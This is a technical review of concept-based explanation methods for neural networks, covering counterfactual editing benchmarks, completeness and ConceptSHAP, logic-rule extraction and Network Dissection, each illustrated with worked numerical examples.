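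These tests were easy for the generator. The pasted object always had the same size and position, and the researchers chose two scenes that the classifier tended to confuse, because the classifier ignored the object when the scenes were more distinct. For real faces the true effect was unknown, so they compared their estimates with one from StarGAN, an image generator known for realistic changes of hair colour. In a dataset where 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, the estimated effect of blonde hair on a male-or-female classifier was 0.52 with StarGAN, 0.59 with generated pairs and 0.51 with edited originals. These results are encouraging, but the two generators could share the same fault.

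### When the counterfactual is imperfect

A counterfactual is the input as it would have been with the concept changed. In the second row of the table, edited originals recovered only about half the true effect, and in a dataset where 99% of the horizontal and 50% of the vertical bars were red, they gave an estimate of 0.04 instead of 0.39. A generator that fails to change the concept in half its edits halves the estimated average effect. One that also changes something else can produce an estimated effect where there is none. For example, when a generator that should add b also adds a in 10% of its edits, the estimate for b is 0.2 instead of zero. Generators trained on confounded data are prone to this, and Goyal and colleagues give the example of one that draws cars when asked for bicycles.

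Editing can also introduce other changes that affect the classifier's output. Suppose a language model rewrites an answer to remove a concept that adds 0.5 points to its score, but the rewrite's smoother prose adds 0.3. The score then falls by only 0.2. *RATE* (2024), which studies reward models (networks that score the answers of language models), compares this rewrite with a second one, made by rewriting the first to put the concept back. If the second rewrite restores the concept without polishing the prose further, both scores include the extra 0.3, and the difference between them is the correct 0.5.

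Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on a generator. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and changing a random dummy label should have none. On coloured digits, their generator scored 0.152 on the first check, where the maximum was about 0.2, and 0.003 on the second. They say that passing does not make an estimate correct. A generator that adds *a* whenever it adds *b* could pass both checks, because the dummy label is unrelated to everything else and changing it would not add *a*.

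Better image generators reduce some of these errors. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a layer of named concepts into a diffusion model, so that a user can switch a concept on or off while most of the picture stays the same. But the method also preserves correlations between features. This should make the pictures more plausible, but isolating the effect of b requires holding a correlated a fixed.

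### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

With text, people can write the counterfactuals. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, keeping everything else constant. One edit might change the lobster from excellent to terrible, and another might remove any mention of food. With the originals, this gave 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

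For each pair of reviews, the collection gives a direct measurement of the effect, which is the model's output on the edited text minus its output on the original. On average, changing the food from negative to positive raised the rating predicted by BERT, a language model fine-tuned for this task, by 1.90 stars and human ratings by 1.84. For service, the increases were 1.42 and 0.98. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and the four aspects do rank in the same order, but the effect of service was about 45% larger for the model than for people.

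They then tested whether explanation methods could predict these changes without seeing the edited review. They calculated each method's error as the average distance between the predicted and measured changes, using three kinds of distance. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of two classes by (−0.6, +0.6) and an explainer predicts (−0.3, +0.3). The cosine distance is zero because the predicted direction is right. The difference in length and the Euclidean distance are both 0.42. Euclidean distance responds to errors in both direction and size.

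A simple baseline did best. It took another original review with the aspect labels that the edited review should have, and used the model's output on that review as its prediction. For BERT, this beat TCAV and most of the other methods, although one that removes a concept from the activations tied with it on direction. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the baseline was given the aspect that would change and its new value, while TCAV and several others received no information about the direction of the edit. Abraham and colleagues also had to adapt TCAV to give a sensitivity for each class on each review instead of a share of inputs, so its poor result is not a direct test of the usual TCAV score.

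Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used the edited reviews for training. A causal proxy model starts as a copy of the model it has to explain. It learns to match the original model's output on ordinary reviews and, when a review comes with an instruction such as "food becomes negative", to match the original model's output on the edited text. One version receives the instruction as an extra symbol at the end of the review. The other reserves a block of activations for each concept and replaces that block with the corresponding one from a different review, where the concept has the desired value. The replaced block is the only sign of the change, so training pushes information about the concept into it.

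Both versions beat the best earlier results. For BERT, the Euclidean error fell from 0.74 to 0.45 when the training pairs came from human edits. When each review was instead paired with another that differed in one aspect, the version with the extra symbol reached 0.63. Adding the same counterfactual texts to an older method's training data barely helped, so the gain seems to come from imitating the model's response to a change, not from the extra data alone. Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to write the edited review, and it came close to the proxies when its prompt contained human edits.

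The proxy has an advantage in this test because it learns from the same kind of human edits that supply the correct answers. It is also a separate network, so its predictions apply to the original only as far as it imitates the original accurately. Wu and colleagues propose replacing the original with the proxy, since the proxy classifies reviews about as accurately and predicts its own responses better than it predicts the original's.

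### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

Human edits only approximate what someone would have written if the concept had been different. A diner who had terrible food might have written a different review altogether, not the same review with one adjective changed. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by specifying how each text is generated. They define which concepts influence which, draw values for the concepts, and have GPT-4o write the text from those values, a writer's persona and a template. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it, and generate the text again with the same persona and template. The three datasets cover nurses' interviews about workplace violence, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants.

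Asking a language model to edit the text had beaten matching on *CEBaB*, but matching did better on the new datasets. The best method matched each text to a similar one with the desired concept value, judging similarity by the activations of a network fine-tuned on the task. Its average error was 0.34, compared with 0.55 for the language model's edits. Toker and colleagues also measured how often each method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect. Matching scored 0.74 and the edits 0.49, about the same as guessing. They suggest that language models imitate human editing well, which helps only when human edits are the standard. The matching methods may have a similar advantage on the new datasets, because they pick their texts from the same process that generated the correct answers, so neither benchmark shows which method is better in general.

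These effects need careful reading because changing one concept also changes the concepts it influences. In the job applications, gender influences an applicant's quality label only through concepts such as education and work experience. A model that does not use gender can therefore show an effect of gender because it responds to education. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o had low sensitivity to demographic concepts and attribute this to training meant to reduce bias. In the job applications, its sensitivity to race was 0.42, while the effect in the generating process was 0.64. The pattern does not hold for workplace violence, where its sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of the five models and above the true effect of 0.48. GPT-4o was also not trained on these artificial datasets, so there is little reason to expect it to reproduce their effects.

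The same measurements can test a language model's explanations of its own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates how much each concept in a question affects the answer by removing or replacing the concept, then compares this effect with the influence that the model's explanation implies. It reports each effect with a 90% credible interval, which is useful when a causal claim rests on only a few edited questions.

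### Finding concepts by clustering pieces of images

All these measurements test concepts that a person chose. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which looks for concepts automatically. It takes about 50 photographs of one class and cuts each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that some segments show a texture and others a whole part or object. It enlarges every segment to the size of a normal photograph, runs it through the network and groups segments with similar activations. After removing outliers, it treats each remaining group as a concept and computes its TCAV score. *FastCAV* (2025) still uses this procedure but computes the vectors faster. CRAFT, which also came after ACE, splits activations into additive parts instead of clustering them.

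People found the groups coherent. When 30 participants had to spot the odd one out among six images, they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants agreed less on what to call the groups. On average, 56% described a group with the most common word for it or a synonym.

The players' jerseys were the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs the researchers inspected, so this could have been another case of confounding. To check, they pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. The network classified the basketball collage as basketball, and for 20 of the 100 classes it recognised more than 80% of such collages. Removing the top five concepts from ordinary photographs made it misclassify over 80% of those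 it had previously classified correctly. These tests change the input, so they are better evidence of dependence than the TCAV scores are. However, a photograph with pieces missing looks unlike anything in the training data, so the holes themselves may cause some of the errors.

### Do the concepts suffice?

A list of important concepts can still leave out most of what the model relies on. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) therefore measure how much of a model's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available. They split the model f into a first part, which turns an input x into activations, and a second part h, which turns activations into a prediction. The concept scores v(x) record how closely the activations for each part of the input match each concept vector, with weak matches set to zero. A small network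 g learns to convert these scores back into activations, and h makes a prediction from the result. Completeness is

η = (max over g of P[h(g(v(x))) is correct] − r) / (P[f(x) is correct] − r),

where P is the share of test inputs and r is the accuracy of guessing. If the model is right 90% of the time, the concept scores alone allow 74%, and guessing gives 10%, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80.

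ConceptSHAP divides this total among the concepts. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. For concept i in a set of m concepts, the score is

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] · [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other concepts. In effect, it adds the concepts one at a time in every possible order and averages the gain when i joins. Suppose "beak" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "plumage" alone 0.5 and the two together 0.8. Beak adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so it scores 0.45. Plumage scores 0.35, and the two shares add up to 0.8.

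Yeh and colleagues also search for concept vectors that make completeness high while keeping the pieces of input that best match each concept similar. In artificial images where only five of fifteen shapes determined the labels, participants identified all five from the method's best-matching patches, compared with three on average for a version of ACE. In a classifier of film reviews, the method found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97, covering two kinds of negative remark and two kinds of more positive remark.

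A complete set of concepts may not be the set the model uses, because g can exploit any information correlated with the real cause. Suppose the correct class is "a is present" and the earlier network, which scores 2a, is always right. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Since b agrees with a in 90% of inputs, g can reach 90% accuracy by treating b as a. The completeness of b alone is therefore (0.90 − 0.50)/(1.00 − 0.50) = 0.80, although b has no effect on the network's score. If the analyst supplies both concepts, ConceptSHAP gives 0.6 to a and 0.4 to b.

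The film reviews show a milder version of this gap. Yeh and colleagues added five short phrases typical of one concept to the end of each review. Phrases from the first negative concept lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases from the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the first misses, which would make it more useful for recovering predictions even if it changes them less. Each of the two ConceptSHAP rankings that Toker and colleagues show contains only one of the three concepts with the largest causal effects.

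Completeness has another blind spot, because it compares accuracies. If the model and the concepts are each right on 90% of inputs but wrong on different ones, completeness is 1 even though they disagree on 20% of inputs. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the concepts' predictions with the model's own outputs, which exposes such disagreements. They also prove that

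incompleteness ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

Reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and those a decoder rebuilds from the concepts. Fidelity error is how much the model's output changes when it is given the rebuilt activations, and L caps how much the output can change per unit change in the activations. With L = 2 and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the incompleteness is at most 0.2. This guarantee also applies to meaningless concepts. For example, a random rotation of the activation space gives new directions from which a decoder can rebuild every activation exactly, so they are perfectly complete but explain nothing to a person.

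### Three answers about one concept

Sensitivity, causal effect and completeness can lead to different conclusions about the same concept because they measure different things. For the network that scores 2a, with difference-of-means vectors for the two concepts, the results are as follows.

| Measure | Question it answers | Result for a | Result for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How fast does the score change as the activations move towards the concept? | 1.56 | 1.25 |
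| Causal effect | How much does the score change, on average, when only this concept changes in the input? | 2 | 0 |
| Completeness | How much of the model's accuracy can the concept recover by itself? | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Only the causal effect distinguishes a concept the class depends on from one that merely occurs with it. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to produce believable inputs with the concept changed. Sensitivity is easier to measure, needing only example photographs and the model's gradients, so it can help choose which concepts to test for a causal effect. Completeness is useful for checking whether the list of concepts leaves something out.

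An average causal effect of zero does not prove that the model's output does not depend on a concept. Yeh and colleagues describe a model whose output depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. With two independent concepts, each present half the time, adding the first changes the output from 0 to 1 when the second is absent and from 1 to 0 when it is present. Every edit flips the output, but the changes cancel, so the average effect is zero. Completeness is also zero for the first concept alone, but it is 1 for the pair. An analyst can detect the dependence only by looking at individual edits, averaging the absolute changes, or testing the two concepts together.

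## When can the relation between concepts and a class be stated as a logic rule?

An importance score rates one concept at a time, so it can't show how several concepts work together. A logic rule can require two concepts at once, forbid a third or accept either of two alternatives. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, extracted such rules from networks that identify 200 species of bird. One rule for the black-footed albatross includes

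hooked bill ∧ medium size ∧ ¬white throat,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The full rule has seven more terms, five of them colours that must be absent. An importance score might show that a hooked bill counts for "albatross" and a white throat against it, but would leave open whether one could make up for the other. Under the rule it can't.

A logic rule can express some combinations of concepts that importance weights cannot. *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) gives the example of a diagnosis that applies when a patient has symptoms A and B, or C and D, but not when the pairs are mixed. The rule is (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Suppose instead that the symptoms had weights a, b, c and d, and the diagnosis applied whenever the weights of the patient's symptoms added up to more than a threshold t. Then a + b > t and c + d > t, so the four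 weights would add up to more than 2t. But A with C must not trigger the diagnosis, and neither must B with D, so a + c ≤ t and b + d ≤ t, and the four weights would add up to at most 2t, which is a contradiction.

The direction of a rule also matters. In strict logic, Poeta and colleagues' example Beak → Parrot means that the network classifies everything with a beak as a parrot, so a beak is sufficient. The reverse, Parrot → Beak, means that everything the network classifies as a parrot has a beak, so a beak is necessary. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili add two relations that involve absence. In the first, no input with the concept belongs to the class. In the second, every input without the concept belongs to the class.

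Ciravegna and colleagues can train a network for either direction of implication. If y is 1 for members of a class and 0 for everything else, and f is the network's output, the loss max(0, y − f) penalises only missed members, while max(0, f − y) penalises only false alarms. Each loss needs a further constraint, because the network could otherwise minimise the first by always outputting 1 and the second by always outputting 0. Their experiments used a loss that penalises both errors, so their rules use ↔ ("if and only if").

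### From concept scores to a rule

*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) describes the most developed version of this method. For photographs, this version uses a concept bottleneck model with concept scores between 0 and 1. The part that predicts the class from these scores has a separate first layer for each class, which learns how much attention to give each concept.

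The layer adds up the absolute values of the weights leaving concept j and calls the total γⱼ. It then multiplies the concept's score by

exp((γⱼ − γₘₐₓ)/τ),

where γₘₐₓ is the largest total and the temperature τ controls how quickly the multiplier falls. Suppose the totals are 3.0 for a hooked bill, 2.8 for medium size, 2.7 for a white throat and 1.5 for grey legs. With τ = 0.7, the value used for the birds, the multipliers are 1.00, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.12. Only concepts with a multiplier of at least 0.5 can appear in the rule, so grey legs drop out. The network still receives their score at 12% of its strength, however, and can use information that the rule leaves out.

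During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the network towards using few concepts. The layer turns the totals into shares α that add up to one, and the extra term is their entropy, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ. The entropy is zero when one concept has a share of one and highest when all the shares are equal. Barbiero and colleagues compared this term with an L1 penalty, which makes weights smaller. In a toy problem where the class depended only on whether exactly one of two features was present, the entropy term removed an irrelevant third feature, while the L1 penalty left it with a multiplier of 0.99.

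The next step is to turn every concept score into "yes" or "no", with a cut-off of 0.5, and to record the network's output beside each combination. This produces a truth table, such as this invented one for 100 photographs.

| Hooked bill | Medium size | White throat | Photographs | Network predicts "albatross" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 24 | 20 |
| yes | no | no | 12 | 4 |
| yes | yes | yes | 10 | 1 |
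| all other combinations | | | 54 | 0 |

Each photograph that the network classifies as an albatross gives a rule for that photograph. Twenty photographs give the rule hooked bill ∧ medium size ∧ ¬white throat, four give the same rule but with ¬medium size, and one gives the first rule but with white throat. To build a rule for the class, the method starts with the rule that covers the most photographs and adds others with "or" as long as this makes the combined rule more accurate on a validation set.

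Suppose all the network's answers in the table are correct. The first version alone raises four false alarms and misses five albatrosses, for a total of nine errors. Joining it to the second makes medium size irrelevant, so the combined rule simplifies to hooked bill ∧ ¬white throat. This rule misses only one albatross but raises twelve false alarms. Because that makes thirteen errors, the method keeps the first version. The method uses the validation set to check whether a rule identifies the true class, so if the network makes mistakes, the method can prefer a rule that corrects them to one that reproduces them.

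### How well does the rule match the network?

Fidelity measures how well a rule's answers match the network's. In the example, the network predicts "albatross" for 25 photographs, the rule holds for 24, and 20 photographs are in both groups. For another 71, the network doesn't predict "albatross" and the rule doesn't hold, so the two agree on 91% of the photographs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that never held would agree with the network on 75%.

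Two other measures, precision and recall, leave out the easy cases. Of the 24 photographs that satisfy the rule, the network classifies 20 as albatrosses, giving a precision of 83%. Precision shows how close the rule is to being sufficient for the network's answer. Recall shows how close the rule is to being necessary. It is 80% here, because 20 of the 25 photographs the network classifies as albatrosses satisfy the rule, and it would be zero for a rule that never held. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × 20/(24 + 25) = 0.82.

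No rule built from these three yes-or-no concepts could exceed 91% agreement, because any such rule must treat all the photographs in a row alike, and this one already follows the majority in each row. The network uses the original scores, so it can distinguish a bill that scores 0.55 from one that scores 0.95. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones when the cut-off merges cases that should be kept separate, though this makes the rules longer.

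The method was tested on four tasks: predicting which intensive-care patients recover, using 90 medical features; telling electoral democracies from other regimes, using 82 political indices; telling even digits from odd, using the scores for each digit; and identifying birds, using 108 visual attributes.

| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of an ordinary network | F1 score of the rules | Fidelity | Terms per rule |
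|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1% | 77.8% | 66.9% | 79.1% | 3.5 |
| Democracy | 94.5% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 90.9% | 3.1 |
| Even or odd | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 50.0 |
| Birds | 93.0% | 93.1% | 95.2% | 99.9% | 3.7 |

These 2021 results show that the extra layer reduced accuracy very little, but the rules themselves did less well. In intensive care, a rule of three or four terms can't capture everything the network has learnt from 90 features, and its prediction differs from the network's for one patient in five.

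The 99.9% fidelity on birds needs the same caution as the 91% above. With 200 species, the network should predict each one for about 0.5% of photographs. If fidelity here is plain agreement averaged over species, a rule that never held would score about 99.5%, only slightly less than 99.9%. The F1 score of 95.2%, which compares the rules with the true species, is more reassuring because a rule that never held could not reach it.

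Good figures for each class can also hide rules that don't fit together. Barbiero and colleagues list these two for intensive care:

- recovery ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬cancer
- no recovery ↔ cancer ∨ (advanced age ∧ ¬normal intravenous fluids on day 1)

A young stroke patient without cancer satisfies neither rule. An elderly patient who has an abnormal fluid intake but none of the three conditions satisfies both. A doctor using only the rules would get no prediction for the first patient and two for the second.

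### Rules that describe a network and rules that run it

In all these experiments, the network makes the prediction and the rule summarises it. How good the summary is depends on where the designers simplify the network. Ciravegna and colleagues compared three designs. The ψ network limits every unit to a few inputs, so each unit has its own short rule, and these combine into a rule for the class. The μ network removes whole concepts but does not restrict the rest of the network. The ReLU network removes nothing from the network. Its units output zero for negative inputs, so for any one example the active units amount to a single weighted sum of the concepts, and the largest weights show which concepts to put in that example's rule.

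| Design | Accuracy, birds | Fidelity, birds | Terms per rule, birds | Fidelity, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ network | 91.9% | 77.3% | 16.0 | 51.6% |
| μ network | 92.2% | 95.2% | 14.7 | 88.4% |
| ReLU network | 92.3% | 89.3% | 60.6 | 75.6% |

Every unit in the ψ network has a readable rule, but the network gives the least faithful rules for the class. In intensive care it predicted with 77.2% accuracy, about as well as a decision tree, so the extraction loses most of the information. A likely reason is that the method rounds the output of every hidden unit to "yes" or "no", and the errors build up from layer to layer.

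A Logic Explained Network can also imitate a separate black-box model, which adds a second approximation. The μ network reproduced the black box's prediction for 79.4% of intensive-care patients, but the rule extracted from the network matched the black box for 88.4%. These figures are hard to interpret because an extracted rule would not normally match the black box better than the network it came from does.

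A rule matches the model exactly when the rule itself computes the answer. Decision trees and rule lists work this way, so their fidelity is 100% by definition, but they can be less accurate or slower. On the bird data, a decision tree reached 81.6% accuracy. A Bayesian rule list, which selects an ordered set of if-then rules from many candidates, reached 90.8%, but Barbiero and colleagues report that it took about three days (265,000 seconds), compared with 172 seconds for their network.

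Later models combine neural networks with rules that compute the output. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, in which a neural network generates a new rule for each input. A fixed logical calculation, which anyone can repeat, then applies that rule to the concept scores. Suppose the network generates the albatross rule "hooked bill ∧ ¬white throat" for a photograph that scores 0.9 for hooked bill and 0.2 for white throat. If "not" subtracts a score from 1 and "and" takes the lower of two values, the albatross score is the lower of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.8.

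This guarantee covers one photograph at a time. The network generates its rules from concept embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can contain more information than the concept scores. Two photographs with identical scores may therefore receive different rules and different answers, and a reader cannot tell from either rule why the network generated it.

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, introduced by *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), limits this freedom. It learns a fixed set of rules for each class during training. For each input, a neural network selects one rule, which computes the answer. An analyst can read the whole set before anyone uses the model. If every albatross rule includes a hooked bill, the model can't predict "albatross" without detecting one.

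The selection remains opaque, so the strength of this guarantee depends on the rules in the set. If one rule were always true and another always false, the choice between them would decide the class, and the concepts would not affect the final step.

### Trees and relations

A decision tree over concepts asks one yes-or-no question at a time. Each path from the first question to a prediction is a rule joined by "and", and all the paths that lead to a class, joined by "or", form the rule for the class. For the diagnosis (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D), a tree that asks about A first produces three paths:

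(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B ∧ C ∧ D) ∨ (¬A ∧ C ∧ D).

This is equivalent to the original rule but has nine terms instead of four, because the tree has to test C and D in two places. The same repetition helps explain why the bird tree's rules averaged 46 terms.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili build trees to explain networks that someone else has trained. They split the network at a hidden layer, copy everything after that layer and retrain the copy to detect a concept instead of a class. This requires examples labelled for the concept and an unlabelled sample of typical inputs, but not the original training data. The copy can detect concepts that are not linearly separable, which a concept activation vector would miss.

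They argue that if the copy can't learn to detect a concept, the concept can't have influenced the class from that layer onwards, because the original network has the same structure. This is a reasonable argument about the network's capacity, but the copy may also fail because it had too few examples or trained badly. Even if the copy learns the concept, the result is ambiguous, because a concept that merely accompanies the real cause, like the hooked beaks of the green parrots, can also look necessary and sufficient for the class.

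Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, list several other methods that arrange concepts in a tree, including CNN2DT and TreeICE. All the rules so far can only describe concepts as present or absent. They can't express where one concept is relative to another, or that one is part of another, unless someone defines each such arrangement as a separate concept. With ten concepts, "left of" alone would require 90 extra concepts, one for each ordered pair.

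Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, developed CoReX to learn relations directly. Their example is a network that separates teapots from vases, where both kinds of object may have a handle, a spout and painted flowers. CoReX first traces the network's prediction back through the filters of its last convolutional layer, to find which ones contributed and where in the picture. It treats each filter as a concept, and a person can give it a name. It then passes the concepts and their positions to inductive logic programming, a method that searches for rules that fit a set of examples. One such rule might be:

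teapot ← the picture contains a handle h and a spout s, and s is to the right of h.

Finzel and colleagues point out that the rule describes only teapots that face right, so the class needs further rules for other orientations. The method is most useful for comparing classes with the same parts, because a list of important concepts would look much the same for both.

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on abstract, everyday and scientific images with several networks, and reported that its rules were faithful to the networks' predictions. They also masked relevant and irrelevant concepts inside the networks to see how performance changed. In a study with human participants, including experts, combined visual and verbal explanations proved useful for judging a network's classifications, compared with either kind alone. CoReX also helped identify and reclassify wrong or ambiguous cases.

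The masking experiment tests whether the network uses a concept, but it doesn't show that the network uses the relation, because switching off the spout filter removes the spout wherever it is. A more direct test would be to move the spout to the other side of the pot and keep everything else the same. If the network still predicted "teapot", the position stated in the rule would be a pattern in the photographs that the network does not depend on.

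### Many rules fit the same data

Different rules may match the same network equally well. The full albatross rule from the μ network requires a tail without a solid pattern, while the ψ network's rule requires a tail with one, so no bird can satisfy both. The researchers gave each species a single set of attributes, based on what annotators marked in at least half its photographs, so at least one of the two rules contradicts the labels.

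This way of labelling makes it easy to find alternative rules, because a rule only has to separate one species' list of attributes from 199 others. If every attribute were present in half the species, independently of the rest, eight terms would usually be nearly enough, since 2⁸ = 256, and many different sets of eight would work. Some species need far fewer terms. Barbiero and colleagues list a rule that identifies the rhinoceros auklet as any medium-sized bird with buff legs. This may separate it from the other birds in the dataset, but it would not be an adequate description for a field guide.

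Barbiero and colleagues measured how consistent the rules were by training each model five times on different parts of the data and counting how often the same concepts returned in a rule. Their network scored 100% for even and odd digits, 46% for democracies, 36% for birds and 29% for intensive care. The score doesn't show whether a change of concepts between runs means that the networks learnt different things or that the method picked different summaries of similar networks.

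Rules that agree on all the available data can still differ elsewhere. For "even", the entropy-based network gave a list of five alternatives, each requiring one even digit and the absence of the other nine, which makes 50 terms. A μ network gave just five terms:

even ↔ ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine.

The short and long rules are equivalent as long as exactly one digit has a score above 0.5. If a smudged image leaves all ten scores below 0.5, the short rule classifies it as even and the long one doesn't. The long rule is the better definition, but it has far more than the nine terms that Barbiero and colleagues take as the limit of what an ordinary reader can handle. The Bayesian rule list was much longer still, averaging 1,352 terms on the same task.

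Even a short and faithful rule depends on the concept scores it receives. If each detector is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three concepts in the shortened albatross rule are correct in about 86% of photographs, compared with about 60% for all ten concepts in the full rule. The scores may also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which is known as leakage. When this happens, the rule does not accurately describe what the network uses.

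The labels used to train the detectors can also be wrong. The rule for the black-footed albatross includes the term "medium size", which in this dataset means 9 to 16 inches. The bird is about 28 inches long, so the rule would exclude it if read literally. The term probably reflects how large the bird looked to the annotators, who worked from photographs that often give little sense of scale. Ciravegna and colleagues call the attribute labels quite noisy.

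Such a rule can still help check whether a model's outputs are consistent. Ciravegna and colleagues trained a network to predict both the species and the attributes of a bird, then made small changes to photographs so that it would predict the wrong species. Rejecting predictions that broke the extracted rules made the system significantly more robust, and the detailed rules from the ReLU network worked best. But the attack targeted only the species. An attacker who knew the rules could try to make the predicted attributes match the false species too, and if that worked, the prediction would pass the check.

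## How are hidden units matched with concepts after training, and when is the match right?

A logic rule needs a score for each concept, but most networks have no unit trained to provide one. Researchers therefore look for units that already respond to a concept. They run a probe dataset through the trained network, compare each unit's activations with a list of candidate concepts, and label the unit with the concept that fits best. Because one concept always fits best, even a unit that responds to nothing a person could name gets a label, so the label needs to be tested separately.

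### Comparing a unit with labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit of a convolutional network as a detector that should outline one concept in every image. Their probe dataset, Broden, merges five collections of labelled images and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For objects, parts, materials and colours, the labels mark the exact pixels. The method has five steps:

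1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold. This region is the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels labelled for each concept, leaving out images that have no labels of that category.
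5. Give the unit the label of the best-scoring concept, provided the score exceeds 0.04.

The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, beaks cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 1,500 − 500 = 2,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25.

Chance alone would rarely produce an IoU of 0.04, even though that cut-off looks very low. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and an unrelated concept covers 1%, their expected IoU is about 0.003. The fixed size of the mask also limits the score. A unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every marked pixel is correct, and it can't pass the cut-off for a concept that covers more than 12.5%. Broden assigns one of eleven colours to every pixel, so the most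 common colour may well cover too many pixels for any unit to match it.

Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed how many units counted as detectors but not how the networks ranked. The cut-off therefore works for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but is much less useful for judging whether a particular unit's label is right.

### What the units responded to

The researchers applied the method to AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. A copy trained to recognise scenes had more of these object and part detectors than one trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene is made up of several objects. Networks that learned without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of them,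 which learned to colour black-and-white pictures and so never received colour as input, had almost no colour detectors.

To check the labels, crowdworkers looked at 15 images for each unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. They accepted 37% of the method's labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of descriptions written by people. These percentages cover only units for which people had already agreed on a description (194 of 256 in the fifth layer). The first-layer figure is low partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early units detect. The method can only assign labels that the probe dataset contains. For example, people described one unit as detecting windows, while the method chose "chequered".

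The researchers also asked whether single units match concepts any better than other directions in a layer's activation space. Suppose one unit outputs w when it detects a wheel and another outputs f when it detects a face. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees replaces them with (w + f)/√2 and (f − w)/√2. The first new unit responds to both wheels and faces, but the next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's answers can stay the same.

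When Bau and colleagues applied random rotations to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), likewise concludes that units are more interpretable than arbitrary axes. So the labels describe something real about how training arranged the layer. But a network doesn't need nameable units to work well. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, significantly reduced the number of matches but left AlexNet's accuracy almost unchanged, at 50.5% against 50.0%.

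### One concept in many units

A layer has far fewer units than the number of concepts a network may need, so at least some concepts must be combinations of units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much a combination adds. They kept Network Dissection's thresholds but learned a weight for every unit in the layer, and marked a position as showing the concept when

Σ wₖ · [unit k is above its threshold] > 0,

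where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. A combination can correct the errors of a single unit. If a wheel unit also responds to clocks, a weight of 1 for that unit and −2 for a clock unit keeps the wheels and removes the clocks.

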